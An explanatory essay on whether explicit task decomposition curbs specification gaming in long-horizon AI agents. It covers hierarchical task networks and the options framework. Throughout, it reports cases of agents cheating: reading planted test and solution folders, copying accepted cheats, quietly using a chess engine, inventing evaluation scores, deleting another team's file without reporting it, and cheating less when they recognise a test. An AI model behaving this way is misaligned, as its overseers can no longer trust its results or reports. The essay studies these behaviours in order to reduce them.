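# Does explicit task decomposition reduce specification gaming in long-horizon agents?

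## What specification gaming is and what it means to decompose a task

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well by the literal statement of a task but misses what its author wanted. It matters most for long-horizon agents, AI systems that take many dependent steps (running commands, editing files, searching the web) before anyone judges the result. Explicit task decomposition divides such a task into subtasks, usually with an order between them. Engineers mostly decompose tasks to make them achievable, but decomposition might also leave an agent less room to fake the outcome, because it has to pass through every stage. Whether it does depends a good deal on what "decompose" means, and the word has at least five meanings.

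### A five-step pipeline

Suppose a company gives an agent a folder of customer records and asks for a model that predicts which customers will cancel. The agent has to clean the records (remove duplicates and broken rows), validate the cleaned table (confirm that its columns and values look right), train a predictive model on part of it, evaluate that model on rows kept out of training, and write a report. An automatic test then checks only that a report with a score exists, but the company wants a score it can trust to predict how the model will do on new customers.

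An agent can pass the test without doing what the company wants in several ways. It can write a report with an invented score and do nothing else. It can go through all five steps but evaluate on the training rows, so that the score mostly measures what the model has memorised. Or it can delete the hard-to-predict customers while cleaning the data, then do every later step properly and still report an inflated score.

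Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, supplies most of the vocabulary for such cases. The *state* is the situation the agent faces at a given moment: here, the files in the folder and the output of the commands so far. An *action* is one thing the agent does, such as running a command. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The *reward* is the number that the environment pays after an action, and the *return* is the total of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

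$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward after the $t$-th action, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

Suppose the company's test gives a reward of 1 when the report appears and nothing before, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$. An honest run of 200 commands then has a return of $0.99^{199}$, or about 0.14. Inventing the score takes one command and has a return of 1. With $\gamma = 1$, both runs have a return of 1, but an agent learning by trial and error is likely to find the one-command route first.

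### Proxy and true objective

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of the term as behaviour that meets an objective's literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. Its everyday example is a student who gets the right answers by copying another's homework but doesn't learn the material. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter. The robot could earn a high reward by putting things in the wrong cabinets and under tables.

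Both cases involve a *proxy*, the measure used to score the agent, and a *true objective*, the outcome its designer wants. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) built this distinction into a set of small test environments. The agent receives a reward, while a separate performance function, hidden from the agent, measures how well it did what the designers wanted. Gaming is hard to measure outside toy environments because no such function is available there.

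Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the difference as a "proxy gap". For a prompt or situation $x$ and an output $y$,

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{\star}(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y),$$

where $r^{\star}$ is the true objective and $\tilde{r}$ the proxy. A gap does no harm if it is the same everywhere, because the proxy then still ranks outputs correctly. The trouble starts when the proxy fails to preserve the true ranking. In the pipeline the proxy gives 1 to the honest report and 1 to the invented one, while the true objective puts them far apart. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, describes what optimisation does next. Among weak agents a high proxy score may well go along with good work, and a strong optimiser finds the places where it doesn't.

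Specification gaming has several overlapping names in the literature. "Reward hacking" here means specification gaming where the target is a reward or a grader. Wang and colleagues cite a narrower formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which reward hacking occurs only when optimising the proxy lowers expected performance on the true objective. An agent that used to produce nothing and now produces invented reports would not meet that definition, because the company is no worse served than before. It is still gaming the specification in Krakovna's wider sense, which is more useful for asking whether decomposition helps.

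### Gaming in training and gaming at run time

An agent can come to game a specification during training or at run time. In training, the agent tries many things, and the training algorithm reinforces whatever preceded a reward. If invented reports are rewarded, the agent becomes more likely to invent them, even if it has no concept of a grader. At run time, the policy is fixed, but an agent given a new task may still find the answer key in a folder and use it, although it was never rewarded for opening that particular folder.

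*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that the rate of run-time gaming can change greatly without further training. The study ran 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before their teammates had submitted anything. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The agents then got a new problem, with no teammates' work to look at. The cheating rate was 70% among those whose first problem had included an accepted cheat, and 32% among those who had seen no teammates' work there either. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated, which is a concern for any scheme that checks subtasks one by one and leaves failed attempts where the next agent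 can read them.

The two routes are connected because training shapes run-time habits. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes current models as pursuing something like apparent task success, through a mix of motivations that did well in training, and attributes this mostly to poor incentives in reinforcement learning. A LessWrong post, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, distinguishes two possible results: "reward-instilled reflexes", which are surface behaviours that persist even when the context makes them pointless, and "flexible reward-pursuit", which adapts its means as circumstances change. It says the problems Redwood lists look like reflexes. Vaid's agents are harder to classify because their cheating rose and fell with what they had just read, though copying a teammate could also be a reflex.

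Task decomposition can be built into training or imposed on a finished model. Rewarding each subtask during training changes which behaviors the model learns, but someone who only has access to a finished model through an interface can't use this method. They can still impose a rule, such as requiring an evaluation to run before a report can be produced. This restricts what the model can do without changing the behaviors it has learned.

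### The chess game with an engine in reach

The definition of specification gaming depends on what the specification's author intended, which can be unclear. Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) tested for specification gaming in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* by telling models to win against a chess engine. Reasoning models such as o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 often hacked the setup by default. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after being told that normal play would not work.

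*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes a more recent version of the experiment, run in November 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The prompt told the model that the evaluation concerned "your ability to play chess" and that the aim was to measure its ability to beat the best chess algorithms. Astra scored only if it won. It had a working directory and Python, and could access the chess engine Stockfish. It used the engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final output.

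Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short file defining them as the capacity to perform a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file did not forbid the engine. Astra read it first in every run, never used the engine, and lost all five games. Hoang then tried 41 wordings three times each and tested the five most promising in ten new runs each. Replacing "ability" with "own reasoning" in the prompt, with no linked file, brought engine use to 1 in 10 runs. A linked file containing only "Your own knowledge." brought it to 3 in 10.

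The wording clearly mattered, though the samples are small. Zero in five is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about 45%, but not with one near the original 100%, and the ten-run tests support the same conclusion.

The original 20 games were specification gaming by Krakovna's definition, which doesn't depend on what the agent understood. The evaluator wanted to learn how well the model plays chess, and 19 wins by Stockfish show almost nothing about that. A clearer specification mostly removed the behaviour. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could plausibly count them as part of its ability, and that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one. That seems right, and it weakens the case that Astra understood a prohibition and ignored it, though Hoang concedes that a test of chess ability reasonably implies choosing one's own moves.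 Astra's silence about the engine is some evidence against the view that it innocently read the task as allowing one, but the prompt didn't ask it to describe its methods.

Brendan Long, a commenter on the post, objected that a user of such a system has to know in advance that it will do what they intend, and can't try every phrasing to find one that works. The objection also applies to decomposition, because splitting a task into five subtasks means writing five descriptions instead of one, and any improvement may come from the extra words rather than the structure. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to give the same words to the agent working on the undivided task.

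### How common gaming is now

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026).

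An older set of models did much worse on a different test. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added a folder named "admin", containing the reference solution and the grader's tests, to each of 89 command-line tasks. File watchers logged any access, so nobody had to identify hacks from transcripts. Five agents each did the tasks under five conditions, from no warning to a plain ban on reading the folder. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

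| Model | No warning | Told a loophole may exist | Warned of an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

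Roth and colleagues regard the second column of figures as the realistic one, because a designer can ask an agent not to cheat but seldom knows which loophole to name. They add that the rates are a lower bound on all hacking, since the watchers cover only the planted files. The no-warning column, however, may overstate cheating, because the folder's README explains what the files are for and never forbids opening them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them, which is closer to the chess ambiguity than to fraud. Other runs are harder to excuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned about loopholes, reasoned its way to the view that applying the reference solution was valid problem-solving. GLM-5.2, forbidden to read the folder, reasoned that it could run the scripts as long as it didn't read them. Among the runs with only the general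 warning, agents hacked more on harder tasks, and half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study of 22 models on 23 hacking exercises, found that instructions had a similar partial effect. With no instruction against cheating, 37.1% of passes involved it. Progressively harsher prompts cut the propensity to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still produced cheated passes under the harshest one. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test infrastructure.

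These numbers depend heavily on the test. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other benchmarks and got hack rates of 78–100% on one and at most 2% on the other. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied on Gray Swan's test, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a benchmark on which Fable cheated about 10% of the time and Opus about 30%. The same post has a more troubling result, which peralice calls very tentative. On one task with a planted temptation, telling Fable 5.2 in the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for its predecessor (57% against 53%). A low cheating rate may therefore be partly due to the model recognising that it is being tested.

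Evidence from ordinary use is more limited. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents that users reported publicly. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them (6.0%) as reward hacking. Nobody knows how many runs had no incident, so this percentage doesn't measure how often gaming occurs. Measured rates of gaming range from under 1% to over 60%, so showing that decomposition lowers gaming requires comparing the same model on the same tasks with and without decomposition.

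### Five things "decomposition" can mean

Applied to the pipeline, the word covers five different interventions.

1. A limit on permitted plans. The designer writes down which sequences of steps are allowed, and the agent can act only within them. A plan that goes straight to "report" is then not available.
2. A set of larger actions. The agent no longer chooses single commands. It chooses among "clean the data", "train the model" and so on, and each choice sets off a routine of many commands.
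3. Rewards for parts. Training pays something for a cleaned table, something for a trained model, and so on, where before it paid only for the report.
4. Checks on parts. After each step a test decides whether that step counts as finished, and the agent cannot go on until it passes.
5. A cut in the optimisation horizon, that is, in how many later steps' rewards training counts when it reinforces an action. With a short horizon, a choice made during cleaning gets no credit for the score it produces three steps later.

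Each kind of decomposition misses different kinds of gaming. A permitted plan prevents an agent from inventing the report in one command, but the agent can follow every step and still evaluate on the training rows. A check on the evaluation step might catch this if it compares the evaluation rows with the training rows. Both the plan and the check could miss an agent that deletes difficult customers during cleaning, because every step happens in order and the cleaned table looks tidy. A shorter horizon is meant to prevent this kind of long-range manoeuvre, but the agent can still game the reward for the cleaning step itself.

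These forms of decomposition also differ in who can use them. Anyone who deploys a finished model can restrict its plans, package its actions or put a check between steps. Only people who can train the model can reward parts of the task or shorten the horizon, because both work through training.

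## Restricting the plan: hierarchical task networks

A designer who wants to restrict an agent to certain plans can use hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, which planning researchers have used since the 1970s. An automated planner works out a sequence of actions before any of them are taken. Many planners receive a goal, which describes how the world should look at the end. In HTN planning, the designer instead names a task and writes rules for breaking it into smaller tasks, and the planner can use only those rules. Under such rules, "write report" alone would not count as a plan for the customer-prediction task, even though it produces a report.

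### What counts as a plan

A *primitive task* is an action that the agent can execute directly. It has preconditions (facts that must hold before it runs) and effects (facts that it makes true or false). A *compound task*, such as "prepare the data", is only a name for an activity. A *method* gives one way to carry out a compound task by replacing it with a *task network*, which is a set of smaller tasks, primitive or compound, with ordering constraints between them.

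Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2014), in *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems*, define a planning problem as six items:

$$P = (L, C, O, M, c_I, s_I)$$

$L$ is the set of facts that can be true or false, $C$ the compound tasks, $O$ the primitive tasks and $M$ the methods. $c_I$ is the compound task to accomplish, and $s_I$ is the set of facts true at the start. Planning begins with a network that contains only $c_I$. The planner picks a compound task and replaces it with the subtasks of one of its methods. Tasks that had to come before or after the compound task must now come before or after all of its subtasks. The planner repeats this until only primitive tasks remain.

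The resulting network is a solution if its tasks can run, in some order that respects the constraints, from the initial state. A primitive task $o$ can run in state $s$ only if all its preconditions are in $s$, and it leaves the state

$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(o)) \cup \mathrm{add}(o),$$

where $\mathrm{del}(o)$ and $\mathrm{add}(o)$ are the facts it makes false and true. A solution therefore has to be executable, and the methods also have to be able to generate it. A goal-based planner keeps the first condition and replaces the second with a test of the final state, so it accepts any executable sequence that reaches the goal.

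Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, illustrate the difference between goals and tasks with a house: buying one achieves the goal of having a house but doesn't accomplish the task of building one. Their formalism also lets users write methods that require a fact to hold before, after or between particular tasks. For example, a user can write a method for driving to New York that applies only if the agent already has a driver's licence. A planner given only the goal of being in New York might send an unlicensed agent to driving school first, which the user may consider unacceptable. Erol and colleagues count the user's ability to rule out such sequences as an advantage of HTN planning. An unwanted sequence that still achieves the goal comes very close to specification gaming, although they were not writing about that problem.

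*SHOP2* (2011) describes the best-known planner of this family, which generates the steps of a plan in the order the agent will execute them. This lets the planner compute the state at each point and check a method's preconditions against it.

### Counting plans for the pipeline

The customer pipeline has five actions: clean, validate, train, evaluate and write report. Suppose none has preconditions and a plan can have at most five steps. The number of possible sequences is

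$$5 + 5^2 + 5^3 + 5^4 + 5^5 = 3{,}905.$$

The company's stated goal is that a report exists, so any sequence containing "write report" reaches it. Of the 3,905 possible sequences of one to five actions, $4 + 4^2 + 4^3 + 4^4 + 4^5 = 1{,}364$ omit that action. A goal-based planner would accept the other 2,541, including "write report" alone. A method that lists the five actions in a fixed order permits exactly one sequence.

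Most of the restriction comes from the order of the subtasks. A method that lists the same five subtasks without ordering constraints permits all 120 orders, and in half of them the report comes before the evaluation.

A goal-based planner could get the same result if the designer gave each action a precondition, so that "write report" required an evaluation, "evaluate" required a trained model, and so on. The precondition on "write report" would be false as a description of the world, because a program can write a report without running an evaluation. Like the method, it would be a rule that the designer imposes, and something would still have to enforce it.

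Methods can also express rules that are hard to state as a list. Höller and colleagues compare them with a formal grammar, a set of rules for generating strings of symbols. Compound tasks are like the grammar's intermediate symbols, primitive tasks are like the symbols in the finished string, and methods are like the rewriting rules. They prove that problems with totally ordered methods generate exactly the context-free languages, the class that contains correctly nested brackets. In the pipeline, methods could replace "experiment" with "train, experiment, evaluate" or with "train, evaluate". The agent would then have to follow any number of training runs with the same number of evaluations, a rule that no checker with a fixed number of internal states can enforce.

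### The argument that this prevents gaming

The case for HTNs as a safeguard needs three premises.

1. Every sequence of actions that games the specification lies outside the permitted plans.
2. The agent can execute only permitted plans.
3. Each primitive task, when executed, does what its description in the planner says.

If all three premises hold, the agent can't game the specification. The argument is valid and works well for the one-command report, but each premise can fail on its own, even in a pipeline this small.

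#### Gaming within the permitted plans

Suppose the company notices that a first model is often poor, and adds a method that lets the agent train and evaluate again before it writes the report. The agent trains 20 models, evaluates each one on the held-out customers, and reports the best score. Every action is permitted and does what its description says, but the score is too high. If every model is really 70% accurate and the held-out set has 200 customers, a single score has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. The best of 20 scores would then average about 76%, assuming the models make independent errors. (Models trained on the same data tend to make similar errors, which would shrink the gap.)

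The designer can fix this by requiring a final evaluation on fresh customers, but only if she has thought of the problem. A method excludes only the ways of gaming the specification that its author foresaw or happened to rule out by being strict. Erol and colleagues' example of the unlicensed driver is easy because the user knows in advance which shortcut she objects to.

#### Plans that don't bind

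Many systems give a language model its plan as text in the prompt, which the model does not have to follow. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan et al., 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four models and eight variations of a plan. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and validate the patch. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction step, and DeepSeek-R1 departed from the plan more than the other models did, in both the phases it covered and their order. Compliance fell by an average of 13% on a harder benchmark.

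Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had models write their own plans and gave them to an executor that didn't enforce them. Across three models and four benchmarks, the share of runs that carried out the declared steps in order ranged from 12% to 68%. The share dropped steeply as plans got longer, which is where one would want the restriction to hold. On a benchmark of real software bugs, Qwen3.6 followed 48% of its shortest plans and about 4% of those with more than ten steps. Stronger agents may do better, since none of the three models is among today's best.

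Software can make a plan binding. In *HTN Planning as a Coordination Layer for Multi-Server MCP Tool Orchestration* (Jacopin, Jacopin and Takahashi, 2026), an HTN planner fixes the whole plan before any tool runs, and an ordinary program then calls the tools in that order. This design needs two language model calls regardless of the plan's length, whereas an agent that chose each of $N$ steps itself would need $N+1$. In three runs of a search for drug targets on live biological databases, the program executed the same eight steps each time. *Soteria* (2026) takes a less rigid approach, checking a model's plan against formal policies before execution and then using a monitor to block any action that would violate them. Its evaluation found no violations with any of the models tested.

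Enforcement also has to cover the actions within each step. If "clean the data" gives the agent a general command line, the agent can write a fabricated report during that step and then complete the other four steps in order. In Roth and colleagues' benchmark, agents opened the planted "admin" folder during ordinary command-line work, and a rule about the order of high-level steps would not have stopped them.

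#### Steps that don't do what their description says

Suppose the agent executes the five steps in order and has no command line with which to bypass them. The planner's description of "write report" has one precondition, that an evaluation has taken place, and one effect, that a report exists. The language model carrying out this step ignores the evaluation result of 61% and writes that the evaluated model is 94% accurate. The precondition and effect are both satisfied, and the agent has followed the only sequence the method permits, but the outcome is no better than that of the one-command report.

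The planner can't detect this because it reasons about descriptions of actions. *Soteria* states that its plan verification assumes tool descriptions faithfully model what the tools do.

How much this matters depends on what a primitive task contains. In Jacopin and colleagues' system, each one wraps a single tool, such as a search of a literature database, which leaves little room for gaming. A primitive task that asks a language model to "write the report" leaves the agent as free as usual. The company could replace that task with a short program that copies the score from the evaluation's output into a template. This would prevent the agent from misreporting the score, but the company would still rely on the evaluation step, where the agent might test the model on its training rows.

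A system can also check the state of the world after each action instead of trusting the predicted effects. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) describes HTN plans that test video games this way. After every action, the software reads the game state and returns to the first unfinished task. Its checks can return true, false or unknown, so a character that hasn't appeared yet doesn't count as evidence that a task is complete. This helps to the extent that the checks are accurate. The software can read a video game's state directly, but nobody can look up whether the score in a report is honest. Detectors that wrongly report a step as finished are a separate problem.

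### Letting the planner add actions

HTN planners fail when the methods leave out a necessary step. If the customer records arrive in a compressed folder and no method includes decompressing it, the planner can't find a plan. One remedy is *task insertion*, which lets a planner add primitive tasks that aren't in any method. The methods still have to generate part of the plan, but the planner can put any available action before, after or between those steps.

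Task insertion also makes it possible for an algorithm to decide whether any given HTN problem has a plan. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* (Geier and Bercher, 2011) shows this, and also shows that no algorithm can do so for every HTN problem without task insertion.

Insertion, though, makes the methods less effective at preventing gaming, because it permits many of the plans they ruled out. With the pipeline's single fixed sequence and a limit of seven steps, only one plan is permitted without insertion. If the planner can insert any of the same five actions, there are 391: the original, 25 plans with six steps and 365 with seven. One of them begins with "write report" and then goes through the whole pipeline, so the company's test passes after the first action. In another, the agent cleans the data, validates it and then cleans it again, which gives it a chance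 to delete the difficult customers after validation. A real agent would have many more actions to insert than these five.

The comparison with grammars leads to the same conclusion. Höller and colleagues prove that with task insertion the permitted sequences form at most a regular language, which a checker with a fixed number of internal states can recognise. A sequence qualifies if it contains the steps of some short permitted sequence in the right order, with any executable actions in between. The planner can therefore insert more training runs, so the rule that every training run must have its own evaluation no longer holds.

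Oota and colleagues tested whether agents kept to their plans, and their test was lenient in this way because it allowed extra actions between the declared steps. Many of the runs that passed could therefore have included actions outside the plan. Even so, most runs failed on three of the four benchmarks.

### Checking a finished sequence

Sometimes nobody can control an agent while it works, but there is a log of what it did. *Plan verification* checks whether a finished sequence of actions solves the HTN problem, meaning that the sequence is executable and the methods could have generated it. With totally ordered methods, this resembles parsing, which a compiler uses to check that a program follows the grammar of its language, and standard algorithms do it quickly. A verifier would reject the one-command report and the plan with a second round of cleaning. It would accept both the honest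 run and the run with the invented 94%, because they have the same sequence of actions.

A log of raw commands first has to be turned into a sequence of tasks. Liu and colleagues wrote rules that sort a coding agent's actions into phases such as "patch" and "validation". Two of them labelled 320 actions by hand to check the rules, and agreement was almost perfect. But the labels record only the kind of action, so an empty test gets the same label as a careful one.

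Their measure of compliance is also looser than plan verification, because it was designed to study agents rather than to enforce plans. It combines the share of planned phases that appear, the share whose first occurrences come in the right order, and a penalty for phases outside the plan. Because only first occurrences count towards the order, the sequence "clean, validate, clean, train, evaluate, write report" would get a perfect score, and a company using such a score as a safeguard would miss the second cleaning.

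Long plans are also difficult to verify. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of specification and verification methods, reports that current verifiers can handle plans of 5 to 30 actions in bounded environments such as household robotics, but not plans of 50 to 500 or more actions in open-ended settings such as software engineering. The openness seems to matter more than the number of steps. Jacopin and colleagues' planner produced plans of up to 611 actions for preparing laboratory samples (run in simulation) because the designers had described every available action in advance. Long-horizon agents mostly work in settings where this isn't possible.

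### Good plans that nobody wrote down

The restriction excludes any plan the methods don't allow, whether good or bad. Suppose validation reveals that half the dates are in the wrong format. An analyst would clean and validate the data again before continuing, but the five-step method doesn't allow this. The designer can add a method that repeats cleaning and validation until the table passes, but the agent can then game the check by deleting problematic records until the remaining ones pass.

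Writing methods is also a lot of work. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025), in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, call the need for a complete and correct set of methods a major obstacle to the whole approach. A bad set can be worse than none. Liu and colleagues found that giving coding agents a poor plan lowered success more than removing the plan did, even though the agents were free to ignore it. Enforcement doesn't always reduce performance, since *Soteria* raised task success by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points over the best alternative. But its policies forbid particular violations and leave the rest of the plan open, which restricts the agent much less than permitting only one sequence does.

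### Methods written by language models

Writing methods by hand is slow, so several recent systems have a language model write them. These methods no longer guarantee that a plan contains only steps a human designer was willing to permit.

*ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) combines a standard HTN planner with ChatGPT. The planner uses its human-written methods whenever it can. When no method applies to a compound task, it sends ChatGPT the task, the current state and the available actions, and gets back a sequence of primitive tasks. It then adds a *verifier task* directly after that sequence. The verifier task changes nothing, and its preconditions are the effects the designer declared for the compound task. If those effects don't hold at that point, the verifier can't run, and the planner rejects the sequence. ChatHTN also puts verifiers after human-written methods, because those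 methods sometimes stopped working correctly when mixed with ChatGPT's contributions.

The resulting planner is *sound*, meaning that every plan it returns achieves the declared effects of its tasks, according to its model of the actions. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested it on package delivery, household chores, and search and rescue. In each domain, they also made one problem impossible by removing a condition. ChatGPT still proposed sequences of actions for these problems, but ChatHTN rejected them all.

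Soundness in this sense protects less well against gaming than the original methods did. A verifier checks the state that a sequence leads to, as a goal-based planner does. Suppose the company declares that "produce a report" has the effect "a report exists", and supplies no method for it. If ChatGPT proposes the single action "write report", the verifier accepts it. All 2,541 sequences that reach the stated goal are acceptable again, at least for that task. The company could declare more effects, such as "the model has been evaluated on held-out customers", but it would then face the original problem of having to list everything it wants. The protection remains only in the parts of the hierarchy where human-written methods still apply.

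Xu and Muñoz-Avila extended ChatHTN so that it learns from ChatGPT's answers. When a sequence of actions passes its verifier, the system replaces the specific names with variables, works out the conditions under which the sequence will succeed, and stores it as a new method. This reduced the number of calls to ChatGPT while solving at least as many problems. Each learned method is a fixed list of actions, so one learned from rescuing two survivors doesn't work for three. The success rate was also low when the highest-level method was missing, because ChatGPT then had to produce the entire plan at once. Nobody has tested whether the system would learn shortcuts, but nothing in its design would prevent it. A shortcut that satisfied the verifier once would become a method, and the planner could use it on every similar task later.

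Other systems have the language model write the whole hierarchy. In *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn 2,270 planning problems from plain English into formal models. About 20% of the ordinary goal-based models it wrote had valid syntax, compared with 1.3% of the hierarchical ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash is several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence of what current language models could do.

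A syntactically valid hierarchy can still describe the wrong task. In one example, a method for moving a block to the table left out the step of lifting it off the block below, but the planner found a plan and reported no error. Puerta-Merino and colleagues point out that even a correct reference model wouldn't be enough to tell whether a hierarchy is right, since two different hierarchies can both be faithful to the same task. They regard checking whether a generated model captures the intended task as an open problem.

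A plan binds an agent only if the agent can't rewrite it, but the game-testing system's language model also repairs the plan during execution. When a task gets stuck, the model patches it and execution resumes. Each task includes the condition under which it counts as complete, so the model could unblock a task by loosening that condition instead of finding a better way to do the task.

One remaining safeguard is to have a person read the plan before it runs. Jacopin and colleagues give this as a main reason for fixing the plan before any tool runs. In their companion work, a language model generates the methods from a description of a laboratory protocol. Reading the methods is more practical than reading the plans, since the drug-target domain has only six methods and ten primitive tasks, while a single laboratory plan can run to hundreds of actions. The reader would be looking for omissions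 like the one in the block example, where a step is missing but every line present is correct.

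## Larger actions: the options framework and its relatives

An HTN planner can stop once it finds a permitted plan, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning keeps looking for behaviour that scores higher. A designer can give such an agent larger actions to choose from. Whether this prevents a hack depends on what the agent can still do with its remaining choices, because training will search them for the highest score.

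### What an option is

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call a larger action an *option* and define it by three parts:

- a start set $I$, the states in which the agent may begin the option;
- an internal policy $\pi$, which chooses the actions while the option runs;
- a stopping condition $\beta$, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state it reaches.

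The option "clean the data" could start whenever raw records are in the folder, run a routine that removes duplicates and broken rows, and stop when none remain. The agent then picks another option. A primitive action also counts as an option that always lasts one step.

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a *Markov decision process*, in which every action takes one step and the next state depends only on the current state and action. Options take varying numbers of steps, so choosing among them is a *semi-Markov decision process*. Sutton and colleagues show that any fixed set of options turns an ordinary task into one of these. The best return available from state $s$ with a set of options $O$ is then

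$$V^*_O(s) = \max_{o} \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma^k V^*_O(s')\right],$$

where the maximum is over the options that can start in $s$, $r$ is the discounted reward collected while option $o$ runs, $k$ is the number of steps it takes, and $s'$ is the state where it ends. Nothing else about the option enters the equation. If the "evaluate" option tests a model on its training rows and this raises the reward, the agent simply learns that "evaluate" is a good choice.

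### Adding options and replacing actions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, cite a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. A much simpler version shows what options change. Suppose the finish is ten squares from the dock in a straight line, and the boat can move one square forward or back. Crossing the finish pays 10 points and ends the race. A power-up on the second square pays 1 point whenever the boat enters that square, and reappears when the boat leaves. With a discount factor of 0.99, going straight to the finish has a return of

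$$0.99 + 10 \times 0.99^9 \approx 10.1.$$

Moving back and forth between the first and second squares forever has a return of

$$0.99 + 0.99^3 + 0.99^5 + \dots = \frac{0.99}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 49.7.$$

We can give the boat three options. "Race" moves it forward until the finish, "return" moves it back until the dock, and "fetch" moves it to the power-up, moving off that square first if the boat is already on it.

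| What the agent can choose | Best return | What the boat does |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, back | 49.7 | Loops |
| Forward, back, race, return, fetch | 49.7 | Loops |
| Race, return | 10.1 | Finishes |
| Race, fetch | 49.7 | Loops |
| Race, return, with switching allowed at any step | 49.7 | Loops |

Adding options to the primitive actions leaves every old policy available and, as Sutton and colleagues note, doesn't change the optimal return, so the loop still has the highest score. But options can change how soon the agent finds a policy. When Sutton and colleagues added options for walking to a doorway in a grid of four rooms, the agent reached its goal much faster, even in the first episode. An agent with "fetch" only has to choose it twice in a row to discover that the power-up gives points again. "Race" would at first delay that discovery by making early finishes more common, but the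 loop would still score more once the agent found it.

Replacing the primitive actions with "race" and "return" removes the loop, because each option has to run to its end, but with "race" and "fetch" the agent can still loop by repeating "fetch". The designer therefore has to consider what the agent can do by combining the options. Five options for the customer pipeline that are each sound on their own would still let the agent report the best of many models, unless something limits how often it can choose them.

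Replacing primitive actions with options can also remove the policies the designer wants. When Sutton and colleagues put the goal in the middle of a room, an agent with only the doorway options could reach it only if it happened to cross it on the way between doorways. In the long run, this agent did worse than agents that also had the primitive actions.

#### Switching before an option ends

The last row of the table describes a common improvement to options. Sutton and colleagues prove that if the agent abandons an option whenever switching looks better than continuing, its expected return never falls. In one of their examples, an agent navigates by options that each lead to a landmark. The agent takes 600 steps if it runs every option to its end, and 474 if it switches early, because it can cut corners. The best route with primitive actions takes 425. They describe switching early as stepping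 outside the original set of options, which is a benefit if the reward is right.

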